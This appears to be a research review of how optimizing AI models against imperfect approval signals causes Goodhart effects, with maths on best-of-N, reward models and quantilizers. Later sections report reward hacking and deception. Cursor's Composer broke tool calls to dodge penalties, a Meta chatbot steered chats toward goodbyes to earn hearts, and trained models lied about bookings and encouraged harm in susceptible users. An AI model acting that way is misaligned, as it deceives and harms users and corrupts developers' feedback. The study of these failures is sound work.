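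Asking more raters may not help. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. When Iyengar took the majority verdict of nine such calls, the rates rose to 95.5% and 53.4%. With p = 0.5, the ceiling would fall slightly, from 64.7% to 64.1%. Extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On GPQA, however, extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

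*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the ceiling on programming. Models of varying ability wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems. The benchmark's original tests served as the imperfect rater, and a much larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts still couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because the weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first tries.

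Accuracy among accepted answers can also fall as attempts continue, because questions differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. 58% of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. On these figures, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. Most tasks that reach a second attempt are hard, so the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

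With unlimited attempts, the model would solve 72% of the tasks, up from 56% after one attempt, but it would also submit a wrong program for 28% of them, up from 11%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free.

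A more capable model raises p but may also write more convincing mistakes. Across 17 models on the same kind of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns how many accepted programs are wrong. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so few of its accepted programs are wrong, even though each wrong one is more likely to pass. With reward models, wrong answers from a stronger model also passed a fixed threshold more often, but this difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each model.

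### Why small trials can't settle the question

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ROC curve to connect the average edge to the tail. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score threshold falls. The area under it is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, which is another measure of the truth's average edge. The accuracy of best-of-2 depends only on this area and on p.

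At very large N, accuracy depends instead on the slope of the curve where it starts, at a threshold so high that almost nothing passes. This slope is the limit of the tail ratio. Two curves can enclose the same area but start with very different slopes. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts with a vertical rise and accuracy eventually reaches 100%. Adding candidates can reduce accuracy only if the curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere. The curve for the case where wrong answers vary more is not concave, because its slope starts at zero.

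Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small N does not determine accuracy at larger N. Whenever accuracy has a limit below 100%, other ways of scoring the answers give nearly the same accuracy up to any chosen N, but then their accuracy goes to 0% or to 100%. They also found a milder version of this in practice, when several judge models gave almost identical results on one primary-school mathematics problem up to N = 3 and then diverged.

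The limit applies to some reinforcement learning too. If the reward is a pass or a fail, then as the penalty for moving away from the starting model approaches zero, the ideal trained model gives only accepted answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model did. Its accuracy then equals the pass/fail ceiling. A real training run may not reach this ideal, but a longer run wouldn't raise the ceiling.

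*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines how errors in different parts of the reward scale affect reinforcement learning. In one case, the reward model ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. Results look acceptable while the trained model stays close to the starting model, then collapse as it moves further away. A reward model that is accurate only when ranking the best answers can be enough to guide training.

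### What the general theorems establish

The examples above use a few convenient distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for a broader setting, in which the measure being optimized equals the true goal plus an error. The goal can be any quantity, such as the overall quality of an answer. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

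When the goal has an upper limit and the errors are exponential, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the goal improves at first, then stays constant however high the measure goes, like the plateau at 55%. With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, the goal keeps improving, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis, although its correlation with the measure weakens extremely slowly among the top candidates. With power-law errors and a goal that has an upper limit, the goal rises as the measure increases, then falls sharply back to its level before any optimization as the measure increases further.

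They give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% of candidates may do harm. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The guide assumes small errors, so it gives no usable cutoff for a correlation of 0.10. But it shows that even an excellent measure can be too weak for strong selection.

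A measure with heavy-tailed errors can still be an excellent guide among the top candidates if actual value follows a power law with a thicker tail than the errors, because a huge score then usually means huge value. This might apply to choosing research projects, a few of which may be worth thousands of times more than the rest. It doesn't apply to a factual question whose answers are only right or wrong, since one correct answer can't be more correct than another.

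Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the analysis to RLHF with a KL penalty. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a trained model gives its usual answers, except that with a small probability c/t it gives an answer with an enormous score t. This raises its average score by about c. When scores are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to do this shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model can therefore get a very high average score while staying extremely close to the starting model and being no more useful.

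This shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the model can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

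They also prove two results for selection by a threshold, which is closer to best-of-N. Both assume that the errors are independent of usefulness. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness, average usefulness returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail, such as a normal one, and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without limit. Exponential errors have tails just too heavy for the second result, which is consistent with the plateau at 55%.

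### The independence assumption

The reassuring results for light-tailed errors mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. For factual answers, this means correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount. The assumption fails when ratings of wrong answers vary more than ratings of correct ones, even if the tails are as light as in the harmless normal case. Accuracy then falls past 50% towards zero.

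The independence assumption probably fails for persuasive falsehoods. Raters catch clumsy inventions but miss skilful ones, so the errors in their scores depend on how an answer is wrong. A fabricated source can raise a wrong answer's score a lot, while a correct answer may not need one. Costello and colleagues' participants, for instance, didn't mark down the side that made more false claims.

A dependence between the error and the goal can matter even if it looks harmless on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail when the goal is worse. Strong optimization then makes the expected goal infinitely bad. Kwa and colleagues give a simpler example with light tails. Usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and errors, which have a standard deviation of 2, occur only in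 answers with usefulness between −1 and 1. These middling answers dominate the top scores because only they can be greatly overrated. The paper gives the limit of average usefulness as 0, although direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. In either case, average usefulness stops growing, whereas it would keep growing if the errors were independent of usefulness.

Optimizing a measure can improve the goal even when the measure's error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* lets the goal and the error be correlated but assumes they are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the measure then improves the goal without limit. This is because, in a joint normal distribution, the average goal is a straight-line function of the measure, so an edge that is positive in the middle is also positive in the tail. The same paper gives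 an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower, and there optimization drives the goal to its minimum. Assuming joint normality therefore can't settle whether the edge changes sign among the highest scores, because it rules out that possibility from the start.

### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify but were also consistent with a light tail.

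Because random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also used a search algorithm to look for text that Starling would rate very highly. The search found higher scores, but only for text that the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write. Making the model produce the best example 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, roughly that of best-of-N with 1.7 million candidates, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection raises the score more for the same divergence, so Starling doesn't seem to have the kind of tail that makes a KL penalty useless.

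The finding is encouraging but limited. Kwa and colleagues measured the total score, not the error in it, although they argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They tested only two reward models, didn't search every possible text, and didn't measure human raters. Light tails also don't establish independence. Gao and colleagues had already found that true quality can decline under strong optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence best explains the difference, but they also think Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

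In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the theorems. They argue that errors in training objectives are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Dorner and colleagues' proof supports this last claim if developers have only accuracy figures from small trials. But the theorems don't show how common harmful dependence is, and an unknown dependence could also favour the truth, for example when raters can check a demonstration themselves.

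Developers can also measure the tail instead of guessing its shape. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that uses answers already labelled as correct or wrong to test whether high scores are reliable, and separately to estimate how many candidates a developer can safely compare. Collecting these labels takes a lot of work. To get 100 answers from the top 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to score a million candidates and then check which of the 100 are correct, using a method more reliable than the raters themselves.

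## How much optimization an imperfect approval signal can bear

If wrong answers vary more in score than correct ones, comparing more candidates first raises accuracy and then lowers it. The table shows the number of candidates that gives the highest accuracy in the model with two normal distributions, when half of the candidates are correct. The edge is in standard deviations of correct answers' scores, and the spread is the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores divided by that of correct answers' scores.

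| Edge | Spread of wrong answers | Best N | Accuracy at the best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 52.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | about 30 | 55.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 5 | 56.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | about 30 | 61.1% |

Doubling the edge raises peak accuracy more than halving the extra spread does. Accuracy can also be fairly flat around the peak. In the third row, best-of-10 gives 55.4%, less than half a percentage point below best-of-30.

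### Approval keeps rising past the peak

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer, so average approval can't fall as N grows. In the first row of the table, the median winning score is 1.0 at N = 3, 2.8 at N = 100 and 4.4 at N = 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy falls from 53% to 37% to 13%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the answers were still improving.

An imperfect score doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same error to every answer's score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-N works as well as it would with perfect scores.

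*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the two-distribution model, quality keeps rising when the scores of correct and wrong answers have equal spreads, and rises and then falls when the scores of wrong answers vary more. Quality could fall and then rise if correct answers scored lower on average but included a few demonstrations that raters liked best of all.

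Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, provided quality changes direction at most once as scores rise. Suppose instead that 40% of answers are correct in the bottom half of the scores, 60% from there to the 99th percentile, 30% from there to the 99.99th, and 90% above that. Accuracy is then 58% at N = 5, 33% at N = 500 and 90% at N = 50,000. A developer who saw accuracy fall couldn't be sure it would keep falling.

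Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both approval scores and true scores, which it uses to work out how true quality changes with approval and to calculate the N at which further selection stops helping. The researchers suggest that a stronger AI judge could supply the true scores, but if that judge shared the raters' mistakes, HedgeTune would put the peak in the wrong place.

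### The KL cost of best-of-N

N also limits how far the selected answers can move from the model's usual ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists Gao and colleagues' KL formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N, as an upper bound.

| N | KL divergence, at most | Average percentile of the winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99 |
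| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99 |

The real divergence can be much lower than the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. For instance, if a model has only two possible answers and gives them equally often, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most make one answer certain.

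### The curves Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

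The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. In best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at N = 19, where the divergence is about 2, the gain would be gone at a divergence of about 8, where N is about 8,100. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

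Larger reward models allowed more optimization. As the reward model grew, α rose and β fell smoothly in best-of-N, while in reinforcement learning β fell and α stayed about the same. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The size of the model writing the answers had less effect than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

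No person checked whether the answers were true, so a false answer counted as a success if the gold model scored it highly. Gao and colleagues also thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and they warned that the formulas might fail for models that were.

### Variants that lose less accuracy

Later experiments compared reward-model scores with whether answers were correct. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also derived a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

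C/N + ε × √N

where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers and C measures how rarely the starting model writes the ideal ones. If 1 answer in 20 is correct and the ideal model gives only correct answers, C is 20. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows, because the highest score is more likely to be a mistake. The best N under this limit is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error raises it by only about 60%.

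This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular reward model may do much better. Huang and colleagues add that developers may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual question.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates, N, from the strength of selection. It gives no weight to answers below a cutoff score and makes the chance of choosing any other answer proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. A setting, β, determines how strongly the method favours high scores. Once N is large enough, adding candidates brings the method closer to this distribution without making it more selective, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

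They tested both methods with up to 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests weren't statistically significant. The comparison also used the best value of β for InferenceTimePessimism, and finding that value requires knowing which answers are correct.

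Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this approach is too conservative because it discourages selecting any unusual answer, even a good one. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly for an answer, that answer is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score.

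On GSM8K, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With caution, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

However, most of the improvement may have come from choosing typical answers. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model's score and picked the answer with the smallest penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was still 80.3%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for the combined method and 1.7% for the reward model alone, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse. A preference for typical answers works when the answering model is usually right, but it would also favour a common misconception over a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

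### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits selection more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A developer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people usually take, and ranks the actions by score. The quantilizer then picks at random from the top share q instead of taking the best one. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

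No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If the hidden harm from each action is never negative, the expected harm therefore can't rise by more than the same factor, which is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose the trusted distribution is a model's ordinary answers, and 1 in 10,000 contains an invented source so convincing that the answer outscores all the others. Half of the other answers are correct. Correct answers have an edge of 0.2 over incorrect ones, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

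| Share q that the quantilizer picks from | Answers with an invented source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.01% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 62% |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 60% |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0% |

The invented sources reach the 1/q limit in every row because they score highest. At q = 0.01 they are still rare, and the developer gets most of the benefit of selection.

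Best-of-N has a similar limit, since choosing among N candidates can't make any answer more than N times as likely. But a quantilizer with q = 1/N gets the highest expected score that this limit allows. A developer can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing many candidates and picking at random from the top 10%. Drawing more candidates then makes the cutoff more precise without increasing the optimization pressure.

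The guarantee is useful for rare, serious failures but not for ordinary mistakes. If half of the trusted answers are wrong, limiting errors to 10 times that rate has no effect. When approval scores vary 1.2 times as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, 54% of the top half of answers are correct but only 48% of the top tenth are. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from that top tenth, so it does worse than picking at random from all the answers.

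MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit multiplies when choices depend on each other. With q = 0.1, each choice can become up to 10 times as likely, so a particular harmful sequence of ten choices can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

### What weaker optimization gives up

Limiting optimization sacrifices accuracy when the signal is better than the developer feared. With equal normal spreads, best-of-10 gives 58% accuracy and best-of-10,000 gives 68%, so a developer who stopped at 10 to avoid a decline would miss a 10-point gain.

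Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilizers with full optimization and with imitation of human play on three simulated tasks in which the AI's score differed from the real goal. In a pinball game, for example, an optimizer could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The fully optimized systems exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal.

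But the quantilizers usually didn't beat imitation. Only the most selective one (q = 0.01) did substantially better, and only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also shows that quantilization has the best guarantee only when there is a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. If the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms, imitation is the only safe choice in the worst case.

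Maier and colleagues still favour a limit, because they think pushing general-purpose AI past its unknown breaking point could lead to an irreversible loss of control. If a mistake would be that serious, giving up some accuracy may be worthwhile. The case for a limit is weaker for a system that answers factual questions when the developer can check a sample of its answers and reduce N if accuracy drops.

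### Moving the peak with fresh ratings

Developers can also improve the signal partway through training by collecting new ratings of the model's current answers and training a new reward model on them. The new reward model's training data then includes answers that were unusual for the old one.

Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k, or about 1.4 × β × d for four rounds. The α term doesn't change, so new ratings don't remove the part of the error it represents, such as random noise in the scores.

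The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. If so, the best total distance and the highest possible gold score both grow in proportion to k, so 100 rounds would give 100 times the gain of one. That can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

How much new ratings improve accuracy depends on whether the reward model or the human raters are making the mistakes. Suppose the scores of wrong answers vary 1.2 times as much as those of correct ones because the reward model misjudges unusual answers that people would judge accurately. If new ratings reduced that ratio to 1.05, the best N would rise from 3 to about 30, and accuracy from 52.6% to 55.8%. But if people overrate the same false answers, accuracy will still peak at an N of 3 unless the raters get more time, better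 evidence or help finding the errors.

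## Questions and raters on which the truth has no edge

On some questions, people may prefer a false answer because it is simpler, more flattering or closer to what they already believe. The calculations above covered many answers to a single question, but a model in training answers many questions, and the truth may have an edge on only some of them.

### The best case for each side

Suppose a model can find the most convincing case for the true answer to each question and the most convincing case for a false one. A question's edge is the approval raters give the true case minus the approval they give the false one. If a developer trains only for approval and the search is thorough, the model will argue for the true answer where the edge is positive and for the false answer where it is negative. It will argue for the true answer whether the edge is 0.1 points or 40, so its accuracy equals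 the share of questions with a positive edge, whatever the average edge is.

If edges follow a normal distribution across questions, this share is Φ(average edge / standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose raters score answers out of 100. With an average edge of 5 points and a standard deviation of 15, accuracy is Φ(0.33), or about 63%. With an average edge of only 2 points and a standard deviation of 2, accuracy rises to Φ(1), or about 84%, because the edge varies less across questions.

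The average edge can be an even worse guide to accuracy when edges don't follow a normal distribution. If the edge is +20 on 40% of questions and −5 on the other 60%, the average is +5, but a fully optimized model gives the true answer only 40% of the time. If the edge is +1 on 90% of questions and −20 on the rest, the average is −1.1, but the model is right 90% of the time.

The average still matters before the search is complete. Suppose each question has only its best true case and its best false case, and the model is equally likely to give either before training. Under Lambert's formula for training with a KL penalty, the chance that the model gives the true answer after training is 1/(1 + e^(−edge/β)), where β is the weight of the penalty. Averaging this over all questions gives the following accuracy.

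| Penalty weight β | Average edge 5, standard deviation 15 | Average edge 2, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 59% | 55% |
| 2 | 63% | 70% |
| Close to 0 | 63% | 84% |

A developer who compared these two sources of approval under light optimization would choose the one that does worse under strong optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such reversals can happen with any behaviour, because only under light optimization does a behaviour's average reward determine whether it increases or decreases.

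The truth's edge is hard to measure when each side makes its best case, because researchers would have to find the most persuasive argument for each side. The quiz and conspiracy-theory experiments compared ordinary arguments, and the edge between the best ones could favor the opposite side. The calculation also assumes that nobody replies to either case, and a rebuttal could change the edge on any question.

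### How often approval favours the false side

Shapira and colleagues estimated, for each question, whether the truth has an edge over one kind of mistake, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they are wrong. They took factual questions from standard test sets and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

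They then used best-of-N to select answers from an ordinary model. A larger N made the selected answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. An average over all the prompts would partly hide both effects.

Every prompt contained a false belief, so the 30% to 40% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary questions. It also comes from comparing average scores rather than the best answers on each side, and reward models, not people, gave those scores.

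In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human choices directly, using three large preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers from competing models. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. An AI grader assessed whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it.

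The table shows how often the preferred answer was more supportive than the rejected one, minus how often it was less supportive, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

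Much of the preference for supportive answers was reasonable because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured supportive answers most strongly when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as an unfair account of a quarrel, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured less supportive answers. So the same true answer could raise approval in one group and lower it in another.

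The groups also saw different questions, answers and instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who was rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may correctly learn to reward agreement with them, but then reward agreement with wrong claims too.

### When the model influences what people judge

A model can also affect which question the rater judges. If asked whether a supplement prevents colds, it might describe how many people feel healthier after taking it. It might interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer convincingly, or steer a long conversation toward subjects on which users give generous ratings. Every statement it makes could be true without answering the original question.

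For example, suppose that in 80% of conversations the highest-rated answer is true and receives 60 points, and in the other 20% the highest-rated answer is false and receives 80. A fully optimized model gives true answers 80% of the time, and its average approval is 64. If it can steer half of the first group of conversations onto subjects like those in the second, approval rises to 72 and accuracy falls to 40%, even though raters judge each subject as they did before.

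Even when the model can't change the subject, it learns a behaviour that wins approval faster if it already shows that behaviour fairly often. Under light optimization, how much a behaviour increases on a question is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the extra reward it earns, where p is how often the model already shows the behaviour. Suppose one answer in 1,000 to a hard question contains a correct proof worth 30 extra points, while one answer in five to a personal question contains flattery worth 10. The initial push toward flattery is then about 53 times as strong as the push toward the proof. Longer training may eventually find the proof, but only after the model has learned to flatter.

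A fixed set of prompts prevents part of this drift. Each question keeps the same share of the training data, so the model can't gain by attracting easier ones. Many algorithms also compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the model gets no advantage just because a question is easy. But a fixed set fully prevents the drift only if raters judge each answer against the original question, the conversation ends after one answer, every answer receives a score, and the prompt contains no information about the rater.

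*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer edits code by calling tools, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples received no score. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

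If success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. An attempt with a broken call is discarded and earns 0, so the model does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. The success rate among scored tasks would then rise without the model solving anything new. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward.

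Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tasks, because real users are trying to get something done and notice when it fails. This is plausible for code, which users can run, but less convincing for a false answer that a user never has reason to check.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot. A reward model predicted whether a user would add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. Meta combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, each with its own set of prompts. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. The largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

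The model changed how conversations went even though the prompts were fixed. Users often left a heart as they finished chatting, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. The model answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Its helpfulness score, predicted by a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%.

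### Learning which users to mislead

A model can also gain approval by using information about the rater. Carro and colleagues' models often switched to the side a judge would prefer after reading a description of that judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce similar behavior without any instruction to persuade.

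The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

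There were four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

- **Therapy.** Users described harmful urges and rated the model highly for supporting them. It learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. In one example, it advised a pharmacist on how to take medication from work and sell it to pay for gambling.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip.
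- **Risky decisions.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a pleasant experience if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, including extreme ones.

In the booking setting, honesty was a disadvantage with every user, because users rated the model badly for admitting the error and well for lying. In therapy, only some real people would reward a model for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. Each user's description included hints about their character, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

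Optimizing for ratings can favor harmful encouragement even when only a small minority of users prefer it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful encouragement 4 points above good advice, while all other users rate it 4 points below. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 3.84 points. But if a clue is 100 times as common among susceptible users as among others, about 67% of the users who show it are susceptible, and encouraging everyone who shows the clue raises the average rating. The clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users for this to happen. If half of all users were susceptible, any clue that was even slightly more common among them would be enough.

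The clue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In another version, half of the users were susceptible, and their descriptions differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. When both groups had identical opening messages and no descriptions, the model had to tell them apart through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

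These results show that approval training can produce targeting, but not how often it would with real people. The users were language models following the researchers' prompts, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never worked. Real users also give fewer and less consistent ratings, which would make a rare group harder to learn about.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

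Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but even at 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer without behaving much better toward susceptible users. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

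They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. With bookings, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones.

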